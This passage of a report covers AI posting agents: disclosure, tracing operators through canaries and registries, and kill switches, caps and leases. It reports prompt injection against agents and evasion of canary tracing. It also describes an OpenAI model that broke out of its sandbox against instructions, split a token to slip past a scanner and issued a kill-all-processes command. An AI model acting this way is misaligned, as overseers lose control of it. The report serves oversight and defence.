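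A fall in trust is a loss only if the work deserved more trust than it received. Some caution is sensible if nobody has checked the agent's summary of a paper, and these experiments didn't measure whether readers became too cautious. The rise in source checks is mildly hopeful, since a reader who opens the paper can find out whether the agent is right. In interviews, though, more participants said they checked because of interest in the topic (22) than because of trust (19).

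The policy experiment is a problem for supporters of labels too. If people believe a label and are persuaded just as much, the label alone won't protect them from a convincing error, and they will depend more on the contact address and the corrections. Of the 34 people whom Prajod and colleagues interviewed, 22 preferred the detailed notice and 11 preferred one line, though eight of those 11 wanted a way to open the details. A short label that links to a full statement would suit most of both groups.

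### Dishonest operators and attackers

Someone who runs an agent to harass people won't publish a contact address. The evidence so far suggests that hosts do little to make up for missing disclosures. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics of TikTok accounts run by AI agents. The accounts' owners had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI use in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

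Partial disclosure may even help operators who hide their agents. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that when only some items carry a warning, people believe the rest more, even after researchers explain the labelling policy to them. The hobbyist's label could therefore make an undisclosed agent in the same thread look more human. Hosts should not present a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the post.

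Plenty of harm comes from operators who are careless rather than malicious. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, MJ Rathbun's operator never wanted the attack, and a monitored contact address would have let Shambaugh ask for its removal on the first day. A disclosure rule also gives hosts a simple ground for acting against malicious operators, because a host need only show that an account is automated and undisclosed, not that each post is harmful. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify how an agent behaves. This would reduce reliance on the operator's word, but it wouldn't help with agents whose operators never apply.

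A description of the set-up could help attackers take over the agent. The risk is real when the operator discloses the exact model version, because anyone who knows it can test prompt injections on a private copy until one works, then plant that one where the agent will read it.

However, secrecy provides only modest protection. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts still get past models' safeguards about half the time. The hobbyist's agent reads strangers' text six times a day, so an attacker who plants one injection per run gets ten attempts within two days, whatever the profile discloses. Anyone can also work out the timetable from the times of the posts.

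A reasonable compromise is for the operator to publish the provider, model family, framework and approximate schedule, but keep private the access keys, server address, exact model version and how the agent receives instructions. Whether to publish the persona file is harder to decide, because it shows outsiders what the operator told the agent but also shows attackers which rules to work around. The operator can give readers most of the benefit by publishing a summary and keeping the dated originals for anyone investigating a complaint.

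### A disclosure statement for the invented example

The following statement is an illustration. The agent, its operator "J. Marsh" (a name for the hobbyist) and the incidents are all invented.

> An AI agent writes and posts everything on this account automatically, and no human approves its posts before they appear. J. Marsh, a private individual, set up the agent and is responsible for what it publishes. The agent does not represent a university, company or journal. It reads new papers on sleep research and posts summaries, comments and replies. It has no email account and can post only from this account and one with the same name on a site for discussing papers. It has instructions not to give medical advice, discuss authors' private lives or accuse anyone of misconduct, but it may fail to follow them. Marsh reads only some of the posts after publication, so it is best to check a paper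 before relying on the agent's account of it. The agent runs every four hours and takes up to three public actions each time, or at most 18 a day. It runs on OpenClaw with a Claude model from Anthropic and does not switch to another company's models. Readers can send corrections and complaints to the address at the top of this profile. Anyone who doesn't want the agent to reply to them or discuss their work can write there with "opt out" in the subject line. Marsh reads messages every evening, UK time, and pauses the agent while looking into a complaint about a named person. Marsh can stop the agent by switching off the schedule and withdrawing its access to both accounts, but up to 18 more actions may appear before Marsh sees a message, and nothing stops the agent automatically if Marsh is away. On 9 September 2026 the agent misstated a paper's sample size and repeated the figure in two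 later posts. Marsh corrected all three the next day and added the instruction about accusations of misconduct on 12 September. This notice was last updated on 1 October 2026.

Each post would end with a shorter notice, such as "AI agent, no human review. Corrections: see profile". The hobbyist would also turn on the host's flag for automated accounts, if the host has one.

For a hobbyist whose attention is already slipping, the hardest promise to keep is reading messages every evening. A researcher who relies on that promise may wait for an answer instead of complaining to the host. If the hobbyist can check messages only one evening a week, the statement should say so, and should add that the agent could take 126 public actions between checks.

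## Tracing an agent to its operator

A researcher misquoted by an agent can write to the contact address in its profile, if the operator gave a real one and still reads the messages. Otherwise, someone has to trace the agent. Attribution means linking a public action to the agent that performed it and to that agent's operator. Both links are necessary because knowing which program wrote a post doesn't reveal who runs it.

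An operator may attach a public name to the agent, so that anyone can see who is responsible. The operator may instead use a resolvable pseudonym, a public label that a trusted party such as a registry or a court can trace to the person behind it. Or there may be no link at all. Which of these applies can depend on who is asking. Shambaugh could find no link from MJ Rathbun to its anonymous operator, but the companies whose models the agent called presumably had a customer account on file.

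An agent's statement about who operates it is weak evidence. The model may have guessed the name or picked it up from a stranger's message, and an operator who wants to blame somebody else can put that person's name in the persona file. A true statement can also expose an operator who never agreed to be named, for example when an agent names its operator in an argument on Wikipedia. Readers should treat such a name as a lead and check with the person before repeating it.

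### The argument for traceability

The argument's first premise is that redress needs someone to answer for the agent. Software can issue a correction, but a meaningful apology or damages must come from a person or a company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that AI agents are not legal entities. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, compare tracing with three other ways to hold agents to account: watching them, giving them public reputations and restricting them in advance. They argue that someone can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have no one to sue. This seems right for serious harm but is less convincing for a misquotation, since the host can delete the post without knowing who runs the account, and that may be all the misquoted researcher wants.

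The second premise is that reputation doesn't restrain an operator who can discard it. If a host bans an agent, the operator can open a new account and load the same persona file. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. People who write under pseudonyms can abandon them too, but they have to write each new persona's posts themselves. The premise is weaker for established agents, because an operator who has spent a year building an audience stands to lose it, even if the operator is anonymous.

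The third premise is that existing methods of investigation are too slow. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) accept that investigators can solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they are concerned about the number of cases. They cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. They base their expectations about the volume of future cases on a forecast of business adoption and a comparison with the backlog of reported software flaws. They give no count of agent incidents that nobody could trace, so this premise is plausible but not well established.

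Together, the premises support a system in which someone can trace an agent to its operator, even if the general public cannot.

### The case for anonymous operators

Naming operators publicly exposes them to harassment. Chan and colleagues warn of doxxing (publishing someone's private details, often so that others can threaten them), and Shambaugh withheld his clues about MJ Rathbun's operator for a similar reason. Operators of scheduled agents are unusually at risk because thousands of strangers may be angry about a sentence the operator never read.

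Political speech is a stronger reason for anonymity. Someone living under a repressive government might run an agent that summarises court rulings every morning, and could be imprisoned if their name were public. Chan and colleagues also expect reduced anonymity to discourage whistleblowers and the expression of new ideas. The operator chose the agent's subject and sources, so its posts are at least partly the operator's speech. The objection that anonymity should protect people and not programs is more convincing when one person's hundred agents pose as separate citizens, because anonymity then hides how few people are speaking.

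The stakes are lower for hobby projects, and a person whose agent posts bird sightings may give up if they must first register an identity document. He and colleagues add that individuals and small businesses have reason to keep their identities from platforms and trading partners, which can exploit the information commercially.

### Can a resolvable pseudonym satisfy both sides?

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means authenticating someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

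The compromise depends on who should be able to request the operator's identity and on what grounds, but it leaves both questions open. If only a court can open the record, the misquoted researcher would have to sue over one sentence, and would probably give up. If a complaint form is enough, anyone who wants to harass the operator can fill it in. An intermediary could avoid much of this problem if it forwarded complaints without revealing the operator's name and suspended the pseudonym when nobody replied. It would then need to disclose identities only in serious cases.

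To preserve reputation as well, the intermediary would have to tell a host when a new account belongs to someone the host has already banned, which it could do without giving a name. A dissident still has to trust that the government can't compel the intermediary to identify them and that nobody will steal the intermediary's records. A resolvable pseudonym therefore suits most hobbyists and companies in places with dependable courts, but some political speakers may be safe only if nothing links the pseudonym to them.

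### Agent identifiers and identity binding

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that show which AI agents are involved in an interaction and could link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" would hold further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) assigned the identifier to an instance of a system, such as one chat session, just as a registration identifies a particular Boeing 747. Identifying only the model would be of little use, because many operators share it.

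*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning inside one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. The hobbyist's two account names are local, so the match between them doesn't prove that one agent uses both accounts.

*AICID* (2026) describes an early version of a global registry for AI systems that contribute to research. Each system has a public profile page and a permanent identifier, such as AICID-5282-9748-4313-4513. The minimum record includes the system's name, type, model, version, published work and human operator. A journal could request the identifier with each manuscript and look it up automatically.

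How reliable a registry entry is depends on how it was checked. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that verifies the operator through biometrics and uses cryptographic proofs to show that the agent is running the registered code. That would make it harder to attach a trusted identifier to different software, though the registered code can still produce a false quotation. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every agent to one or more identified legal persons.

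All these schemes work only if operators register and hosts ask for the identifier. Suppose the hobbyist never published the disclosure statement, and the agent attributes to a researcher a sentence that isn't in her paper. If the paper-discussion site required an AICID-style identifier, she could click through from the comment to the hobbyist's name, or write to the registry if the binding were confidential. If the site doesn't require an identifier, the hobbyist has little reason to get one. Identifiers also create a risk for the hobbyist, since Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal them or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

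### Canary-based tracing

Chocron and colleagues designed a method for tracing an agent without its operator's cooperation. The person harmed sees the agent's posts but not the model account behind them. The model provider has logs for each account but doesn't know which of its many sessions led to the complaint. A canary, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it, can link the posts to the account.

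An authorised party, such as a host's abuse team or the police, does the tracing. After receiving a complaint, it places the canary in text the agent is likely to read and records when the agent reads it. It then sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider. The provider searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the matches. The provider can warn or suspend the customer itself, or return the candidates for further investigation. The authorised party doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions, and the provider doesn't tell the operator about the request.

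If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be an invented reference code. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation. When they put codes on web pages, ordinary software sometimes removed them by shortening or summarising the page before the model received it.

For harder cases, the researchers use properties of the content, such as a page's topic or a speaker's mood. Any one property is common, so the authorised party picks a secret combination, for example five from a list of 30. The provider then looks for sessions that contain at least three of the five. If each property appeared independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, about 0.9% of conversations would match by chance. Real properties tend to occur together, so the researchers measured the error rates directly.

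| Test material | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The results are promising, but the conversations were synthetic and none of the material came from a provider's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

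Even an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches if 10,000 conversations were active during the window. A stricter rule, which required six of the nine properties, reduced the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. With a scheduled agent, the authorised party can instead repeat the looser test with a new canary when the agent returns in four hours. If the errors were independent, this would leave only two or three false candidates.

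The hobbyist's agent sometimes checks replies to its posts, so the paper site's abuse team could post a reply containing a reference code shortly before eight o'clock. If the agent read it on that run, Anthropic could search a window of a few minutes and find the hobbyist's account. Without the disclosure statement, the team wouldn't know that the agent used Claude and would have to ask other providers too. The researcher couldn't order the search herself, but her complaint might work in place of the code, because any passage works if it is long enough and unique within the window. Anthropic could then forward her complaint to the hobbyist without telling her who the hobbyist is.

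This would work only while the agent was running and the provider still had the relevant logs. The same search could unmask a government's critics, so Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authorised requests, record them for audit and review each match before acting on it.

### Split-knowledge identity

He and colleagues describe a national identity system for AI agents in China that divides the information about each operator between two government bodies. Neither body can identify an operator alone, and no app, host or trading partner holds either part. Some of the researchers helped build the system. The paper predates the system's launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and includes no performance measurements.

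An individual operator first proves their identity, including by a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends the State Information Center a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name. The operator then registers the agent's public key, the shareable half of a pair of cryptographic keys, with the Center, and the agent receives a credential showing that it belongs to a verified person. The Center can match an agent to a reference number, but only the ministry can match that number to a person, and the ministry has no record of the agents.

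When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents proof derived from the credential, and the service keeps a record. To trace the agent, a legal authority orders the Center to provide the reference number and then the ministry to provide the corresponding name, and only that authority sees both.

If the hobbyist's agent used this system, the misquoted researcher would know that a real person was behind it but couldn't identify them herself. She would have to persuade a legal authority to begin a trace, which it might not do for one false quotation. He and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a private route for victims would also help platforms and others who want to expose operators. A working contact address would probably help her more than this system.

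The split protects against a data leak or a curious official at one of the two bodies, but offers little protection against the state, which can compel both. No technical control blocks an improper request, the operator isn't told about a trace, and no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of logs to check for abuse. He and colleagues acknowledge these limits and conclude that nobody should deploy such a system where courts don't credibly constrain the tracing authority. They leave open whether China meets that condition. They also concede that a scheme requiring several parties to combine cryptographic keys would resist abuse better, though it would mean re-engineering the national identity service.

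Even without knowing the operator's name, hosts that share records can build a profile of an agent's activity, because its identifier stays the same across services. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person.

### Signed automated requests

The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops technical standards for the internet, is preparing a way for automated programs to identify themselves to websites. The current proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), became a working-group document on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

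The operator, or the company that provides the agent, creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website receiving the request fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can recognise the same sender next time, and can limit or block requests linked to that address. An impostor who copies only the agent's name will fail the check.

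A valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is harmless, and Meunier and Major note that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise their programs. They recommend keys that represent a role or company, because a key tied to one person would make that person easier to track. Most web requests carry no signature, so an unsigned request isn't evidence of evasion.

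The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a format in which an operator can publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. By contrast, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to filter and limit bots without linking a request to a specific sender.

Signatures alone would do little to help the misquoted researcher. She can see the comment but not the signed request that delivered it, and the host already knows which account posted the comment. If both of the hobbyist's hosts checked signatures, they could confirm that the same agent was using both accounts. The researcher could reach the hobbyist only if the web address led to a personal site or a card with contact details.

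### Where the designs stop working

| Design | Several model providers | Model on the operator's own machine | Operator who means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identifier | Still works | Still works | May not register, or may use a false identity |
| Canary trace | Every provider involved must take part | Fails, because no provider has logs | Less reliable |
| Split-knowledge identity | Still works | Still works | May not register, or may use another person |
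| Signed requests | Still works | Still works | May not sign, or may change address |

A canary trace might have worked on MJ Rathbun even though its operator switched between providers, because whichever provider handled a given run would have received the canary. The trace would have failed if that provider hadn't taken part.

Only the canary method can trace an operator who refuses to register or sign anything. Chocron and colleagues also tested it against operators who tried to avoid detection. When the operator was well informed, the share of marked items found fell slightly for web pages, to 93.9%, but much further for hacking exercises, to 71.4%, and for conversations, to 19.2%. A separate test with nine properties instead of five still found 84.7% of marked conversations. In further tests, evasion left the hacking agents solving fewer than half as many exercises as before.

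The other designs can put pressure on a malicious operator only if hosts turn away agents without credentials, and to do that hosts must first distinguish agents from people. He and his colleagues also expect a black market in verified identities, which they say has accompanied every real-name registration system. Their system lets one person register any number of agents after a single identity check, so a trace may lead to someone who sold their identity or had it stolen, rather than to the person who ran the agent. The person named in a trace is still the right one to question first.

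## How an operator stops an agent

Reaching the operator helps only if the operator can and will stop the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack on Shambaugh and let the agent run for six more days. Even an operator who wants to stop the agent immediately may switch off one part and leave others running, because the schedule, program, accounts and model are separate.

### Kinds of stop

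People use "stop" for several different things, and each leaves something behind.

| Kind of stop | What the operator does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent but keeps its files, accounts and schedule | The agent can resume, with any mistaken notes still in its memory |
| Stop the current run | Ends the work in progress | The next run starts on time |
| Cancel future runs | Disables the schedule | A run that has already begun carries on |
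| Remove the power to post | Withdraws access to the accounts | The agent keeps reading, drafting and spending money on the model |
| Retire the agent | Shuts everything down for good and archives the files | Old posts stay online unless somebody removes them |

A pause is probably enough if the agent got a sample size wrong. If a stranger has taken control of it through a prompt injection, the operator should remove its ability to post before investigating.

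### Requests and kill switches

A message telling an agent to stop is just more text in the model's input, and it works only if the model follows it over its other instructions. The message may also not reach an agent in the middle of a run until the run is over. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that ends its ability to act, whatever the agent does. For example, a host that has cancelled an agent's access key rejects the agent's posts.

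OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that did not follow an instruction about where to post its results. OpenAI was testing the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then opened a pull request on the public site.

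The model got round a technical barrier as well as an instruction. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It openly explained that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The hobbyist's agent runs briefly, so it has far less time to look for a way round a barrier, but any agent's kill switch should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

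The ability to turn an agent off is often called interruptibility. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper OpenAI published in 2023, describes it as crude but "a critical backstop". The paper proposes that developers make graceful shutdown on request one of an agent's primary goals, above whatever else it is doing. This would make shutdown requests more reliable. The paper also proposes that an agent be unable to halt or tamper with an attempt to shut it down, which calls for a kill switch.

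Asking the agent to stop can still be useful, because an agent that obeys may finish a half-written correction or save its notes. The operator can send the request and begin the shutdown without waiting for an answer.

### A complete stop, in order

Suppose Marsh, the hypothetical hobbyist, learns at 9:10 that the agent has accused a researcher of faking data. The last run began at 8:00 and the next is due at noon. Stopping the agent completely takes six steps.

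1. Marsh revokes the agent's access keys on both hosts' websites. This comes first because it is the quickest way to prevent new posts, and it works even if Marsh can't reach the server. On some sites, changing the password leaves existing keys valid, so Marsh has to cancel the keys themselves. The agent is still running, and can still use any channel that Marsh has forgotten, such as an old blog.

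2. Marsh disables the scheduler. Disabling only the job that reads papers would leave the heartbeat running. *Day 3* notes that OpenClaw's ordinary list of jobs doesn't show the heartbeat, so an operator could switch off everything on the list and miss it. Turning off the whole scheduler stops both. Any run that has already begun continues.

3. Marsh ends the OpenClaw process and any sub-agents, which are further agents that the first one started to do part of its work. If Marsh did this before disabling the scheduler, an automatic restart could bring back the schedule too. A sub-agent on another machine may keep working, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends that the original user be able to shut down every one. Posts that the agent has already handed to another company's service are unaffected.

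4. Marsh empties the queues at any outside posting services. These services publish items later from their own servers, often with their own permission to use the account. Cancelling the agent's key may not cancel that permission, so a post queued for Thursday could still appear on Thursday. If an item is due within minutes, Marsh should do this step first.

5. Marsh revokes the model key at Anthropic, so that a forgotten copy of the agent can't use it to write anything new. A copy with another provider's key, or with a model on its own hardware, would still work. So would a job that doesn't need a model, such as a script that repeats a fixed message.

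6. Marsh checks from outside, on another device and without logging in. The useful times to look are just after noon and just after four, when the agent would normally have posted, and after the time of the last item in any queue. OpenClaw's controls could show everything as off while a second copy kept posting from an old laptop.

ForgingApps combines some of these steps in a single pause command, and a named person, Ivaylo, can also pause all the company's agents at once. The page doesn't say who does this when Ivaylo is unavailable. Marsh has the same problem and could give a trusted friend a way to revoke the keys.

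### A scheduler the agent cannot edit

An agent that manages its own cron jobs can undo the second step even if it isn't trying to resist being stopped. According to *Day 3*, an OpenClaw user can ask for a recurring task in chat, and the agent will create the job with a built-in tool. MJ Rathbun's operator used this sort of arrangement for nearly all of that agent's reminders.

Suppose Marsh deletes the paper job but forgets the heartbeat. On the next heartbeat, the model may read a note with the instruction to cover new papers every four hours, find no job that does so, and create one to repair what looks like a fault. The agent could also follow an instruction planted in a stranger's comment and add a job that Marsh doesn't know about.

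Marsh can reduce the risk by listing the tools that each job may use and leaving out the one that creates jobs. Without such a list, a job gets every tool the agent has. An agent that can run commands on the server might still change the schedule from the command line, so it is safer to keep the scheduler under a separate account or on a machine the agent can't log in to. OpenClaw already lets only operators create "command jobs", which run a fixed command without a model, and the model can't change that command.

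The agent loses some flexibility. If it reads about a conference talk at three o'clock, it can suggest an extra run, but Marsh has to schedule it.

### Caps, triggers and leases

Every step so far depends on somebody noticing the problem. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It can become impractical within two weeks even for a hobbyist with one agent, so the agent also needs controls that stop it automatically.

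These controls belong in a gateway between the agent and the hosts, called the "posting gateway" here to distinguish it from OpenClaw's Gateway, the program that runs the agent. The posting gateway holds the access keys and never gives them to the agent. To publish, the agent sends its text to the posting gateway, which checks that the operator's permission is still valid, that the agent is under its limit and that nothing has triggered a pause. If the action passes, the posting gateway adds it to the count and sends it to the host. If any check fails or can't be completed, the posting gateway sends nothing. It should run on a separate machine, because an agent that can read the gateway's files can take the keys and post directly.

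A cap limits the number of public actions in a given period. The hobbyist's agent already has a limit of three actions per run, but that limit is in the prompt, so the model can exceed it. A cap in the posting gateway holds even if the model doesn't follow the prompt or a fault makes it post in a loop.

A trigger is an event that pauses the agent automatically. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* compares triggers to a stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. Marsh might have the agent pause after any complaint to the contact address, or after 20 replies within an hour when two would be normal. A second AI model that looks for bad posts would catch more kinds of problems, but the paper warns that a prompt injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack the second model. Counting replies avoids this risk because no model has to read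 them.

A lease is permission to act that expires unless the operator renews it. The 2023 paper similarly suggested that agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them. Unlike caps and triggers, which respond to activity around the agent, a lease responds to the operator's absence. If Marsh falls ill or loses interest, the agent stops publishing without anyone having to find out who runs it. Marsh has to renew the lease personally, through a login the agent can't use, because a script that renewed it every morning would remove this protection.

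### How much gets out before a stop

The number of public actions an agent takes before it stops is its rate of action multiplied by the sum of the detection time and the stopping time. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

The hobbyist's agent can take 18 public actions a day, or 0.75 an hour. If Marsh notices a problem after 24 hours and takes half an hour more to stop the agent, the formula gives 0.75 × 24.5, or about 18 actions. Because the agent posts in batches of up to three, the real number could be a few higher or lower. Halving the stopping time would prevent about a fifth of one action, while noticing the problem 12 hours sooner would prevent nine. Marsh should therefore work on noticing problems sooner before trying to make the switch faster.

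| Controls | Operator away for | Most public actions after the operator's last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six days | 108 |
| Rolling cap of five a day | Six days | 30 |
| 24-hour lease | Six days or longer | 18 |
| 24-hour lease and rolling cap of five a day | Six days or longer | 5 |

The last two rows assume that Marsh renews the lease at the last check, between two runs. Six runs then fit into the remaining 24 hours. A longer absence would raise the uncontrolled total, but the figures with a lease would stay the same.

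The totals of 108 and 18 depend on the agent following its prompt. If a fault made it post 30 times in each run, the lease alone would allow 180 actions, but the lease and cap together would still allow only five. The cap has to be rolling, meaning it counts actions from the previous 24 hours. If the count restarted at midnight, the agent could take five actions in the evening and five more after midnight. The cap should also cover both of the agent's accounts together, since separate caps would double the limit.

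A cap of five posts cuts the possible output of Marsh's agent by nearly three-quarters. It also limits only the number of posts, however harmful each one is, and a single post was enough to harm Shambaugh. An operator who can't accept even one bad post needs a review gate.

### Kill switches in algorithmic trading

Trading firms have faced the same problem at much higher speeds. According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013), faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while processing 212 customer orders. At roughly 89,000 orders a minute, even a short delay in stopping the software mattered. Knight lost more than $460 million.

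Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but the firm didn't act on them that day. It hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and it lacked sufficient written procedures for serious technical incidents. Marsh's contact address has a similar weakness, because a complaint sent in the morning waits until the evening unless it triggers a pause.

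The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often shortened to RTS 6, requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches with written procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw every order or any subset. Marsh's six steps could have met a similar standard if Marsh had written them down and had every login ready.

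RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This resembles a lease that expires after a number of actions instead of hours. The rule is stricter than Marsh's rolling cap, which lets the agent resume the next day whether or not anyone has looked. Firms must also issue alerts within five seconds of a problem, and regulators and trading venues must always be able to reach the monitoring staff.

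The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, mainly aims to block bad orders before they reach the market. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers must stop orders that exceed preset financial limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) states that these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer who trades through the broker therefore can't loosen the financial limits on its own orders. The posting gateway applies the same principle, so the agent can't loosen the limits on its own posts.

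FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, suggests in *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015) that firms be able to disable an algorithm "with a minimal number of steps". Under FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a limit that a firm raises temporarily should return to its old value afterwards. This precaution also suits posting caps. If Marsh raises the cap for a busy conference week, the posting gateway should lower it automatically when the week ends.

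None of these rules covers an agent that posts about research papers, but they are more specific about stopping than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. The EU's kill functionality cancels unfilled orders, which correspond to posts still in a queue. A published post is more like a completed trade, because stopping the agent does not undo the effect on people who have already read it.

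### False alarms and half-finished work

A trigger that pauses the agent after any complaint lets anyone silence it, including a researcher who resents fair criticism. A burst of replies may mean that the agent has insulted somebody or that it has found an interesting paper. For a hobby project, a needless pause does little harm, since the summaries only appear a day late. A pause is riskier for an agent that posts flood warnings, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that shutting down an agent in an emergency may do more harm than good. The operator of such an agent needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over.

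Marsh can also make the stop narrower. A complaint from a named researcher could block only posts that mention that person until Marsh has reviewed the complaint. This keeps the rest of the service running, but it relies on the posting gateway detecting every mention, and it would be the wrong response if an attacker had taken over the agent.

Too many alarms and renewals can make an operator careless. The 2023 paper raises this concern about approvals, which may become a "rubber stamp" when a person has to give many of them quickly. Marsh might renew the lease from a phone each evening without reading anything. The renewal page could help by showing the day's posts, with a prompt for a short note on any that caused a complaint. FINRA similarly recommends that staff at trading firms record why they released an order that a control had held back.

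Stopping an agent partway through a task can create new problems. The 2023 paper describes an agent that is shut down while arranging a meeting for five people, after sending only two invitations. It suggests preparing a fallback, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. Marsh's agent might post a comment criticizing a paper and be stopped before posting a second one explaining that the problem affects only one table. The posting gateway could avoid this by accepting a multi-part comment only when all the parts are ready. Marsh could also keep a notice ready to publish by hand, because cancelling the agent's keys needn't affect Marsh's own login.

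### Testing the switch

An operator who has never tried the full sequence doesn't know how long it takes. As a drill, Marsh could start a run that posts harmless text to a private test account, queue another item in a posting service, and then time the sequence until nothing more can appear. In a second drill, Marsh could let the lease expire and check that the next run publishes nothing. The real accounts need a test too, since their keys and permissions may differ from the test account's.

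RTS 6 requires firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year. That is probably not often enough for software that changes as fast as OpenClaw. For example, when OpenClaw retired HEARTBEAT.md, operators could no longer stop heartbeat tasks by editing that file. Testing the shutdown arrangements after each major upgrade would catch that kind of change.

Drills should include failures of the controls themselves. The SEC criticised Knight's reviews because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. For Marsh, the equivalent test is to crash the posting gateway on purpose and see whether the agent can still post.

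### After the stop

The operator should preserve the records before deleting anything. Marsh can end the agent's process without cancelling the rented server, which may hold the only copy of the run history and the agent's notes. Marsh should also save a private copy of the accusation before taking it down.

A public notice should appear on both accounts soon after the agent stops, even if Marsh doesn't yet know the cause. It could read: "J. Marsh stopped this agent at 9.25 on 7 October after it made a false claim about a researcher. Marsh has removed the post and will publish a correction by Friday." The notice leaves out the researcher's name to avoid spreading the accusation further. Marsh should write to the researcher and ask whether she wants the correction to name her.

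Corrections also have to reach people who repeated the post. OpenAI closed its model's pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. It had read the pull request and used the method. The method was useful, so no harm came of this, but another agent could pick up a false accusation in the same way. Marsh should reply with a correction wherever someone has quoted the claim, and remove the claim from the agent's memory files before any restart.

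OpenAI's account also offers a useful example of how to restart. After pausing internal access to the model, the company turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the overall result isn't. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

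OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

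This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards helped, but OpenAI did the testing and grading itself and didn't publish a detection rate or a count of false alarms. Its idea of low severity is also debatable, since one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a clean result may be partly luck.

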